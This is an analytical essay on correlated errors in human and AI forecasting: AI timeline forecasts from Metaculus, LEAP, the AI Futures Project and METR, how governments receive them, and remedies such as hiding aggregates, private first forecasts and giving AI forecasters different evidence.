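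| Subject | Questions before and after ChatGPT | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 and 11 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 and 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 and 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
| Society | 31 and 15 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Technology | 16 and 8 | 24.9 | 25.0 | −8.1 |

The correlation between the models' column and the human column fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 after it, whereas copying would have raised it. The change was far from statistically significant (p = 0.92) and depends almost entirely on the technology row. Without that row, we calculate correlations of 0.55 before and 0.41 after. Only eight technology questions came from the later period, so a different outcome on one of them would have shifted that row's average for the period by 12.5 points.

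Spiro attributes the resemblance before ChatGPT to models learning human biases from their training text. If so, asking a model for a second opinion could reinforce a mistake people were already inclined to make. This explanation is plausible, but luck could also have produced much of the pattern. If several technology projects unexpectedly failed, both people and models would seem too optimistic about technology. The table has only one model figure for each subject. If that figure covers both periods, 65% to 85% of the questions behind it, depending on the subject, come from before ChatGPT, so it shares more chance outcomes with the earlier human forecasts than with the later ones. The resemblance could then fall after ChatGPT even if nobody had changed how they forecast.

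### Giving people AI assistants

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who gets an AI assistant. In one trial with 991 people, those who could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24% to 28% more accurate, according to Metaculus. The researchers, who included Philipp Schoenegger and Philip Tetlock, also tested whether the assistants weakened the crowd by making people's forecasts less diverse, and found no consistent evidence that they did. That is mildly reassuring, but each person answered only six questions, which isn't many for measuring how strongly people's errors are correlated.

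The experiments on sharing estimates showed that better individual forecasts don't guarantee a better average. The effect on the average depends on whether the assistant makes the mistakes that people already share. Suppose 100 people each have errors with a variance of 1. They all consult the same assistant, which gives everyone the same answer, with an error variance of 0.5. Each person then submits the midpoint between her own forecast and the assistant's.

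| Errors | One person's squared error without and with the assistant | The average's squared error without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People's errors are independent | 1 and 0.38 | 0.01 and 0.13 |
| People's errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the assistant's are unrelated to them | 1 and 0.38 | 0.31 and 0.20 |
| People's errors have a correlation of 0.3, and the assistant shares their common mistake | 1 and 0.53 | 0.31 and 0.35 |

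Individual forecasts improve greatly in every row. The average gets much worse in the first row because everyone adopts half of the assistant's error, which averaging can't remove. In the second row, the average improves because the assistant's error partly offsets the error people already shared. In the last row, which is the case Spiro worries about, the models have inherited human biases and the average gets slightly worse.

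To find out which row best describes real forecasters, researchers would have to ask each person many questions and compare errors between people, with and without the assistant. Giving different people different models would also help, because a trial with only one model may exaggerate how alike forecasts become in a crowd that uses several. The difference might be small, though, because the models' own errors are so similar.

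### How one piece of evidence can count several times

When AI forecasters read human forecasts and people consult AI forecasters, the same evidence can come back to a forecaster who has already used it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bill's sponsor has won over some doubtful members of parliament, and this news justifies raising the estimate of the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 70%.

1. Traders read the report and push the market price up to 70 cents.
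2. An AI forecaster finds both the report and the price. It treats them as separate pieces of evidence and forecasts 84%.
3. A person sees the price and asks the AI forecaster. She assumes that the two are independent, concludes that the chance is 93%, and buys until the price reaches 93 cents.
4. Another AI forecaster finds the report and the new price, and forecasts 97%.

The second step counts the report twice, because the price already reflects it. The third step counts it three times, once through the price and twice through the AI forecast. By the last step, the report has been counted four times. Nobody has learned anything new since the newspaper came out, so the right forecast is still 70%. Eyster and Rabin studied this kind of double counting, but here some of the forecasters that mistake copied evidence for new evidence are AI programs.

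The example assumes that everyone adds up evidence as if it were independent. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the price, it did something closer to averaging, which wouldn't push forecasts to extremes. But averaging can keep forecasts too close to an outdated price. Suppose the price is 70% and new evidence justifies only 40%. An AI forecaster averages the two and reports 55%. A person whose own research also points to 40% then averages her 40%, the AI forecaster's 55% and the market's 70%, and submits 55%. She thinks she has given the old price a third of the weight, but it has half, because it also has half the weight in the AI forecast.

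She could correct for this if she knew how the AI forecaster had used the price. Some systems list their sources, but a list doesn't show how much each source affected the answer. The price may also have reached the model indirectly, through an article whose author had looked at the market but didn't mention it.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately. Market prices appear in search results, Gemini moved its forecasts towards the prices it saw, and people became more accurate when they could consult an AI assistant. None of these studies followed a piece of evidence through the whole loop, and Spiro found no measurable influence of AI models on the community prediction in early 2023. The claim that the loop distorts published forecasts is therefore still conjecture. The possibility is more serious now than in early 2023, because the best AI forecasters have become about as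 accurate as the best people, and deferring to them is more often sensible.

Small random bets like Rasooly and Rozzi's could test the whole loop, from human crowds to AI forecasters and back. Researchers could place such bets in one market and record whether AI forecasts of the same event follow the price. They could then show those forecasts to a randomly chosen group of participants, hide the market from all participants, and measure how much of the original price change reappears in the forecasts people submit.

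## How independent AI timeline forecasts are and how official bodies use them

No one has yet traced a single piece of evidence through the full loop between human crowds and AI forecasters. The influences on AI timeline forecasts are easier to trace, because the people who publish them usually say what changed their minds. Many cite the same measurements, and some cite one another.

### The main current forecasts

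Metaculus has run two questions about general AI since 2020. The harder one asks when someone will announce a system that passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a person. The system must also meet other standards, including one for robotics. The easier question asks about "weakly general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small market that resolves by the harder Metaculus question's criteria.

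Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation.

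The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

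The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, combines an explicit model with its members' judgement. Its main milestone is now the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Middle half of the probability |
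|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Manifold traders | April 2026 | General AI | 2036 (mean) | |
| AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 | |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | |
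| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | |

These central estimates are different kinds of figure. Manifold's is a mean, which a small chance of very late dates can pull years beyond the median. The LEAP experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and their median of 2050 applies only if it happens. For the overall probability to be 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the panel's figures puts that at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but 2050 is several years too early to be the experts' even-odds date.

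### Shared measurements

Several of these forecasts rely on work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks the agent can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time human professionals take to do it.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) call this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

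A small change in the doubling time can move the forecast date by more than a year. Suppose agents can do 1.5-hour tasks and the milestone requires tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there takes 10.4 doublings, or 57 months at the old rate and 42 months at Kokotajlo's new one. His model also lets progress speed up, so it gives earlier dates than this calculation, but it depends on the same measured trend.

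The LEAP panel forecasts METR's time horizon directly. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest task AI could complete with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists who answered afterward may also have moved their AGI forecasts earlier, as may Metaculus users who saw the same result. If METR's tasks are tidier than the work of a real company, forecasters who extrapolate from them will tend to make the same error of predicting AGI too early.

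The AI Futures Project's November forecast depends even more on a single source, METR, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. They then used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

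| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each gain on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

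A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson also pointed to 2027, assuming AI can improve itself through software alone. The six methods mostly agree on one year, but they are not fully independent, because the same few people chose them and several use the same information about one company. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report was their biggest single source.

They also report that, less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times by November a chance of under 4%. Either progress was faster than the model predicted or METR's estimate was too high, and METR itself would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Methods that take the estimate as given can't show which explanation is right. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted most of the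 evidence METR found most informative.

### Shared people and reports

Some timelines also share authors and reviewers. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a model called Biological Anchors, which estimates when developers will be able to afford roughly as much computation as a human brain performs. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later pooled the published timelines, it gave this model half the weight among explicit models. Among forecasts based on judgement, it gave Cotra's personal forecast 17% of the weight and Metaculus 23%. Her median was 2040 and Metaculus' was 2039. Metaculus users had been able to read her model for two years, so the two forecasts may not have been independent.

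*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for RAND, a non-profit that does research for policymakers. It notes that surveys, markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argues that this consistency across "independent methods" strengthens the signal. A survey of 2,778 researchers does differ from a calculation about computer chips, and having both is better than having two surveys. But the methods are not fully independent, because the people answering the survey can read the calculation, and both change when a new model surprises people.

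RAND's report shows how hard it is to find an independent opinion. For further support, Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. By their own account, it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too. Their source for the trend in prediction markets is a review by Benjamin Todd, who later joined the LEAP panel. Cotra, Kokotajlo and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan gave feedback on the report. Three language models wrote most of the first draft. All of this is public and none of it is improper, but a reader who counts the report as one more forecast for the 2030s would be counting the same evidence again.

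Sarma and colleagues identify the same problem in the AI industry. The companies that invest most in AI often forecast the shortest timelines, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. They may also be spending because they fear that a rival will develop the technology first.

### Whom people defer to

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote timelines in conversation had worked them out for themselves. If so, people were treating one another's views as independent when most of the knowledge came from perhaps ten people, and hearing the same date repeatedly would make them too sure of it.

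Clarke then asked users of two online forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most. In October 2022, 91 people answered. The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below these four. The write-up of the results groups Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with the Biological Anchors model because their views rest on similar assumptions and arguments, so the names are not all separate sources.

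The survey is suggestive, but we can't use it to estimate how common deference is among forecasters in general. Anyone who saw the advertisement could take part, and respondents didn't say how much weight they gave each person. Some may also have said "myself" because it sounds better. One reader later admitted that they had probably claimed an independent view when theirs was a mixture of other people's forecasts and the prevailing mood. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so respondents might name different people today.

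Clarke's remedy is to say whom you are deferring to. A related remedy is to report two forecasts. The first reflects your own reasoning, including any arguments that have convinced you. The second also takes account of what other people believe and how far you trust them. Someone deciding on a career should use the second, but the first is more useful to anyone combining forecasts.

Forecasters who all move halfway towards one respected person's estimate keep half of that person's error in their average, much as people who all consult one AI assistant can share its errors. If ten people with independent errors do this, and the respected person is about as accurate as each of them, their average will typically be less accurate than the average of four independent forecasts.

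Some forecasters already distinguish their own view from the one they would hold after deferring to others. One, who put a 50% chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years, explained that they kept their published figures close to their own view to avoid a cascade of deference. If they deferred to others, their median would be somewhat later and their range wider.

The two can't always be separated. A reader commenting on Clarke's post pointed out that people who think they are responding to a technical argument may really be trusting whoever made it. They also hear only the arguments that others chose to pass on.

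### Whether the forecasts moved together

The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI shifted to a later date in 2025, then to an earlier one in 2026. The February 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the October figures appeared alongside Anthony's (2020) question on weakly general AI.

| Date | Median | Middle half of the probability |
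|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Kokotajlo's forecasts followed a similar path, though for slightly different milestones. His median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, late 2029 at the end of that year and mid-2028 by April 2026. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the LEAP panel also came to expect more from AI. On a ten-level scale of how much a technology changes society, its experts' average forecast for 2040 rose by 0.20 levels and its superforecasters' by 0.39.

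Shared news could explain all of this. The reasons the AI Futures Project gave in April were that newly tested models had continued the fast trend and that coding agents had become much more useful. Metaculus users and LEAP panelists could see both developments themselves. Metaculus also shows the same news articles to everyone who opens the question. In October 2025, these included a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Anyone who changed a forecast after reading that report was responding to news of another person's timeline.

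The individual answers on the LEAP panel also don't look like those of a crowd following one leader. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement, either. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

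The timing of forecast changes would be better evidence of copying. If the Metaculus median regularly moved just after the AI Futures Project published a forecast with no new data in it, Metaculus users would probably be following the project. If the median moved when a company released a model, and the project's forecast changed a few weeks later, the release would be the more likely cause of both changes. A few readings a year are too far apart to distinguish these patterns.

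### Forecasters were wrong in the same direction

Forecasts that move together may all be getting more accurate, so checking whether forecasters share mistakes requires questions that have resolved. Some questions on short-range AI progress now have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

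Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a more optimistic forecast than most of the LEAP panel made. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

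Groups with very different backgrounds all expected too little AI progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. This is the clearest sign of correlated error in timeline forecasting, and the error is in the opposite direction from what many critics of short timelines would expect.

But these questions don't provide many separate tests. Progress sped up after 2024, which made nearly every forecast of benchmarks and revenue too low, just as an unexpected boom makes every economist's growth forecast too low. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That may have been reasonable at the time, even though the forecasts proved too low. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, since most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects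 on national output or employment. Someone who underestimated benchmark results in 2026 could still predict AGI too early if the last few abilities turn out to be the hardest.

### Why scores and definitions offer little protection

On most forecasting questions, people who copy a bad forecast eventually lose points, but Metaculus' question on general AI doesn't close until December 2199. The spot score for its question on weakly general AI counts only the forecast standing on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so forecasts made now can't change it.

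Forecasting habits can therefore persist on questions that take decades to resolve. Sarma and colleagues report an analysis of a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the forecast. A forecaster who kept saying "in 20 years" would not have received a bad score within a normal career.

Forecasters define AI milestones differently, which makes it hard to tell whether they agree. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. The two milestones are closely related and the respondents came from the same population, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. *Forecasting AGI* describes an older set of Manifold markets that used a much looser standard, which was whether AI could in theory perform any intellectual task that a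 human can.

Matching dates can therefore hide a disagreement. If one group expects AI to pass a Turing test in 2035 and another expects it to replace every office worker in 2035, they have very different views about the pace of AI. A reader who sees only the dates will think the forecasts confirm each other.

The LEAP panel avoids some arguments over the definition of AGI by asking its members to forecast whether more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer but makes each forecast partly a forecast of other forecasters' opinions. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for progress by 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would fall on the border between two scenarios might have answered 50% for each. Critics objected to treating such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.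 The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Two AI forecasters on a treaty

AI systems that make forecasts might seem to offer an outside opinion on these questions. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%.

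The answers of 1% and 2.2% correspond to odds of about 99 to 1 and 44 to 1 against the treaty, so they differ more than they appear to. How much a reader can learn from having both depends on the evidence behind them. Suppose the reader had started at 5%. If each system had used different evidence against the treaty, the reader should combine the evidence and arrive at about 0.4%, lower than either answer. If both had used the same articles and the same observation that such treaties are rare, the second answer would add almost nothing, and the reader should stay between 1% and 2.2%. If both had relied on the record of past arms agreements and that record is a poor guide to AI, even 2.2% could be far too low.

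The blogger discounted both answers, mainly because there is so little evidence on how AI forecasters handle such unusual events. That is a fair reason, but the blogger also admits to belonging to a movement that has put money and energy into getting such a treaty. The agreement between the systems can't settle the matter, because such systems are usually built on leading language models, perhaps even the same one, and the earlier tests of AI forecasters found that models given the same evidence make similar mistakes.

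### How far governments rely on timelines

Shared error in timeline forecasts does more harm if powerful people act on the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, who write mainly for US policymakers, think decision-makers have tended to use forecasts too little. One reason is that officials can seldom learn from a forecast what difference a decision would make. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 doesn't learn whether a licensing law would make AGI safer or only delay it.

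AI timeline forecasts reach governments. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government, in response to a request for advice on its AI Action Plan, that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. RAND's American and European reports presented forecasts of AGI in the 2030s to policymakers in both regions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and the other two documents came from the same publisher and used the same evidence, but an official who read all three might reasonably think that several organisations had reached similar conclusions.

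But a forecast can reach an official without affecting any decision. Anthropic's reply is a company's opinion, and RAND's reports are advice that a government can ignore. To show that an official body relied on a timeline, we would need a government paper that cites the number and a decision that would have been different without it. Neither source provides that evidence, so they support only the claim that governments receive these forecasts.

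Some evidence suggests that timeline forecasts would affect officials' decisions if officials used them. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues would prefer officials to rely less on dates. They suggest preparing for several scenarios and agreeing in advance what would trigger a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Errors in the median forecast would affect such a plan less, but the early end of the forecast range would still affect how soon the preparations have to be ready.

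### What correlation changes for a decision

Suppose that at the start of 2024 an official had five forecasts of some milestone, each for 2030 with a standard error of four years. If the five were independent, their average would have a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 years. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the formula for the variance of an average gives a standard error of 4 × √(0.7 + 0.3/5), or 3.5 years. The five forecasts together would then be about as precise as 1.3 independent ones.

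The central date is 2030 either way. The table shows what happens to the early tail if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Chance that the milestone arrives before | One source | Five independent sources | Five sources with a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 2027 | 23% | 4.7% | 19% |
| 2028 | 31% | 13% | 28% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Now suppose the official could spend $1 billion to have a safeguard ready by 2027, and that it would prevent $10 billion of damage if the milestone came before then. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the milestone coming that early is above 10%. An official who treated the sources as independent would put the chance at 4.7%, expect the safeguard to prevent $470 million of damage, and turn it down. Allowing for the correlation would raise the chance to 19% and the expected damage prevented to about $1.9 billion,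 so the official would buy it.

Correlation also raises the chance that the milestone arrives after 2033, from 4.7% to 19%, which matters to anyone deciding whether to close a training college that AI might make unnecessary. Correlation makes no difference to a decision that depends only on the central date.

Even 3.5 years may be too narrow. The calculation treats the four years as error in each source's estimate, but part of a forecaster's range for AGI reflects things nobody can know yet, such as whether a war will interrupt the supply of chips. All five sources face that uncertainty, so their agreement doesn't reduce it. If it accounted for most of the four years, the official should have put the chance of AGI before 2027 only slightly below the 23% that each source gave.

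## Keeping and recovering independent information

The official who allowed for correlated errors made a better decision but learned nothing new about when the milestone would arrive. The official would have needed forecasters with separate information to learn more about that. Such information is usually easier to protect before anyone forecasts than to recover later, because once a forecaster has seen the crowd's number, nobody can find out what she would have said without it.

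### Hiding the aggregate at first

The simplest safeguard is to hide the aggregate until enough people have answered. In the earlier example of a bill in parliament, each person had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and crowds that could see every answer from the start settled on the wrong answer about 15.5% of the time. If the platform hides the first five answers and then shows how they split, later arrivals settle on the wrong answer about 10% of the time. If it hides the first 21, this falls to about 2%.

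The number of forecasts made while the aggregate is hidden therefore matters more than the number of days it stays hidden. A week is long enough for a popular question, but an obscure one may attract only three forecasters in that time.

The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a site whose users forecast company earnings. According to the Mendoza School of Business, Da and Huang studied 2,516 users who forecast 2,147 earnings announcements. The users' consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when they couldn't see one another's estimates and 57% of the time when they could. Da and Huang also had the site hide estimates for randomly chosen stocks and users, and the consensus was again more accurate when people forecast blind. Estimize switched to blind forecasting in 2015.

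Users who looked at more public information gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts improved, but the consensus got worse, as in several of the laboratory experiments. Hiding the crowd's forecasts can therefore improve the average, but it makes individual forecasters' errors larger. Forecasters can also still see public information elsewhere, such as a market price for the same event.

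### Asking for a private forecast first

An organiser can avoid part of this problem by asking everyone for a private forecast, then showing them the others' forecasts and letting them revise. If the discussion makes the forecasts worse, the organiser still has the first ones. Comparing the two sets also shows how much people changed their forecasts when there was no news. The main drawback is the extra effort, and people may rush a first answer that they expect to change. Scoring the first forecast separately, preferably with peer scores that don't reward copying, gives them a reason to take it seriously.

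Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this procedure on AI forecasters using 202 resolved Metaculus questions. The three forecasters in each group forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and others had three copies of one model. The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

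| Group | Facts given to the members | Before sharing | After sharing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models gained about 4% from reading one another's work, while copies of the same model gained nothing. This is plausible, since a copy rarely produces an argument that the others haven't. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for running four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

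The groups whose members had different facts did not benefit most, although Schneider and Schramm had expected them to because their members had more to tell one another. The facts were probably of too little use. The researchers had a model condense forecasters' comments into three short pieces of information per question, and giving models these pieces did not significantly improve even their first forecasts.

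### Giving forecasters different evidence

Keeping forecasts private does little to make them independent if the forecasters have all read the same articles. An organiser can instead give each forecaster different material. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, using three copies of GPT-5.4 mini on 250 resolved Polymarket questions, each with up to 20 documents. A program gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them, so each copy read 13 or 14 documents when there were 20. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents they had cited, but not probabilities, and forecast again.

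The researchers compared this design with an ordinary debate, in which every copy read everything and saw the others' probabilities. They also tried an intermediate version and repeated the comparison on 231 questions from FutureX, another benchmark. The table shows the Brier score of the average forecast.

| Documents | What the copies exchanged | Polymarket questions | FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|---|
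| Same | Arguments and probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Same | Arguments only | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Different | Arguments only | 0.165 | 0.221 |

Li and colleagues conclude that giving the copies different evidence accounts for most of the improvement. Their FutureX results support this, but on the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities alone was enough. Both changes address herding. In the ordinary debate, the copies' disagreement fell by about three-quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

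Forecasters can do better as a group when each reads only some of the documents, but only if they don't make good use of everything they read. Suppose nine documents each contain an independent error with a variance of 1, and each of three forecasters averages the documents she reads. If all three read all nine, the error of their combined forecast has a variance of 0.11. If they all read the same three documents and each also reads a different two of the other six, the variance rises to 0.15. Language models sometimes use documents poorly, and in one example from the paper, copies that were given all the documents fixated on the same misleading one.

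The split also saved money because the copies processed about 20% less text than in the ordinary debate. But the one forecaster who receives a decisive document may overlook it. The scores were also modest. Someone who knew in advance that 23% of the Polymarket events would happen, and gave that probability for each one, would have scored 0.178, better than the ordinary debate.

### The case against hiding the crowd

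Hiding the crowd's forecast withholds useful information from newcomers and from anyone who must make a decision soon. Forecasters may also waste hours finding what others already know. In the decentralised networks Becker studied, seeing neighbours' estimates made both individual estimates and the group's average more accurate.

But everyone in those networks had first answered alone, so the result supports delaying the exchange of estimates, not abolishing private forecasts. Forecasters can also share what they know without sharing their numbers. Li and colleagues' copies did much better on one set of questions when they exchanged only arguments, and no worse on the other. A newcomer can check and weigh an article about a bill's sponsor for herself, whereas a figure of 70% mostly gives her a number to move toward.

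The objection is strongest for questions that attract few forecasters or change quickly. Four private forecasts from last month may be less useful than one made this morning by someone who has read everybody's comments. A short hidden period makes sense for such questions. A longer one makes sense for questions that will stay open for years, because a few weeks' delay does readers little harm and the effects of early copying can last a long time.

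### Choosing AI forecasters that make different mistakes

The organiser of an AI crowd can also choose its members. Begin and colleagues tested two ways of making copies of one model less alike, using the same simulated markets and factual questions as before. In one trial, they gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic, Bayesian and subject expert. In another, they gave the copies different temperatures between 0.2 and 1.8.

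| Ten copies of Llama | Error correlation | Effective number of forecasters | Market's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Giving the copies different roles reduced the correlation as much as temperature did, with no visible drawback. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of more than 3 points. A single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time, so ten copies in different roles were at best slightly better than one.

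Mixing model families brought the correlation down to 0.40 in separate runs without a market, where copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.60. Comparing the 0.40 directly with the result for assigning roles therefore understates the benefit of mixing families. However, the 0.40 applies only to pairs from different families. In a market with five copies of each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model. If copies have a correlation of 0.60, the average over all pairs is 0.49, and the ten traders are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Reaching the 2.2 that Begin and colleagues report would require ten different families.

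Neither roles nor temperature can supply knowledge that a model lacks. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove a version of this in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for programs that learn from a sample of cases. Rerunning such a program can correct mistakes caused by chance within a run, but not those caused by gaps in the sample. If one case in a hundred is of a rare type and the sample has a hundred cases, there is a 37% chance that it will contain none of that type, and every copy of the program that learned from it may then fail on such cases.

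Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) paired Google's Gemma models with Alibaba's Qwen models. The large Qwen model's errors were more similar to Gemma's than to the small Qwen model's. Replacing one judge's verdicts with a second judgement helped most where the two made the least similar errors. The gain was 10 percentage points in the least similar case and 3 in the most similar, though the study compared only six set-ups.

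Aitchison and colleagues found much the same with forecasts. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro, two models from competing companies, gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding Mantic's own model gained about 2.7. A developer should therefore choose models by comparing their errors on resolved questions. The comparison takes a few hundred questions, and the developer has to repeat it whenever a company releases a new model.

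### Letting different models talk

If the members of a crowd differ, discussion may recover more of their information than averaging does. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each answer alone. The models then exchanged messages of about seven words in a chat room until they agreed on an answer.

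In Study 1, the models saw 14 photographs and estimated how many plastic disks were in the jar in each. The mean of three models' first estimates had an average squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, which fell to 0.164 when the models talked and agreed on an answer. Showing the models one another's numbers without a conversation helped less. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking in this study or in Study 2, where the models rated research papers.

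In Study 4, the models predicted the group winners and knockout matches of the 2026 World Cup before each round, without search tools. For 31 of the 44 events, averaging the answers that four groups of models had each agreed on was more accurate than averaging the twelve separate forecasts.

However, Google's model was more accurate alone than the groups that included it, so someone who knew this beforehand should have used only that model. But in Study 2 Anthropic's model was the best and Google's did worse than the groups, so the best member was hard to identify in advance. A mixed group is then a reasonable way to guard against choosing the wrong model. It costs more to run, and its members no longer count as separate forecasters, because after discussing the research papers the models mostly repeated the agreed rating when asked again in private. Anyone combining several groups should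 count each group as one forecast.

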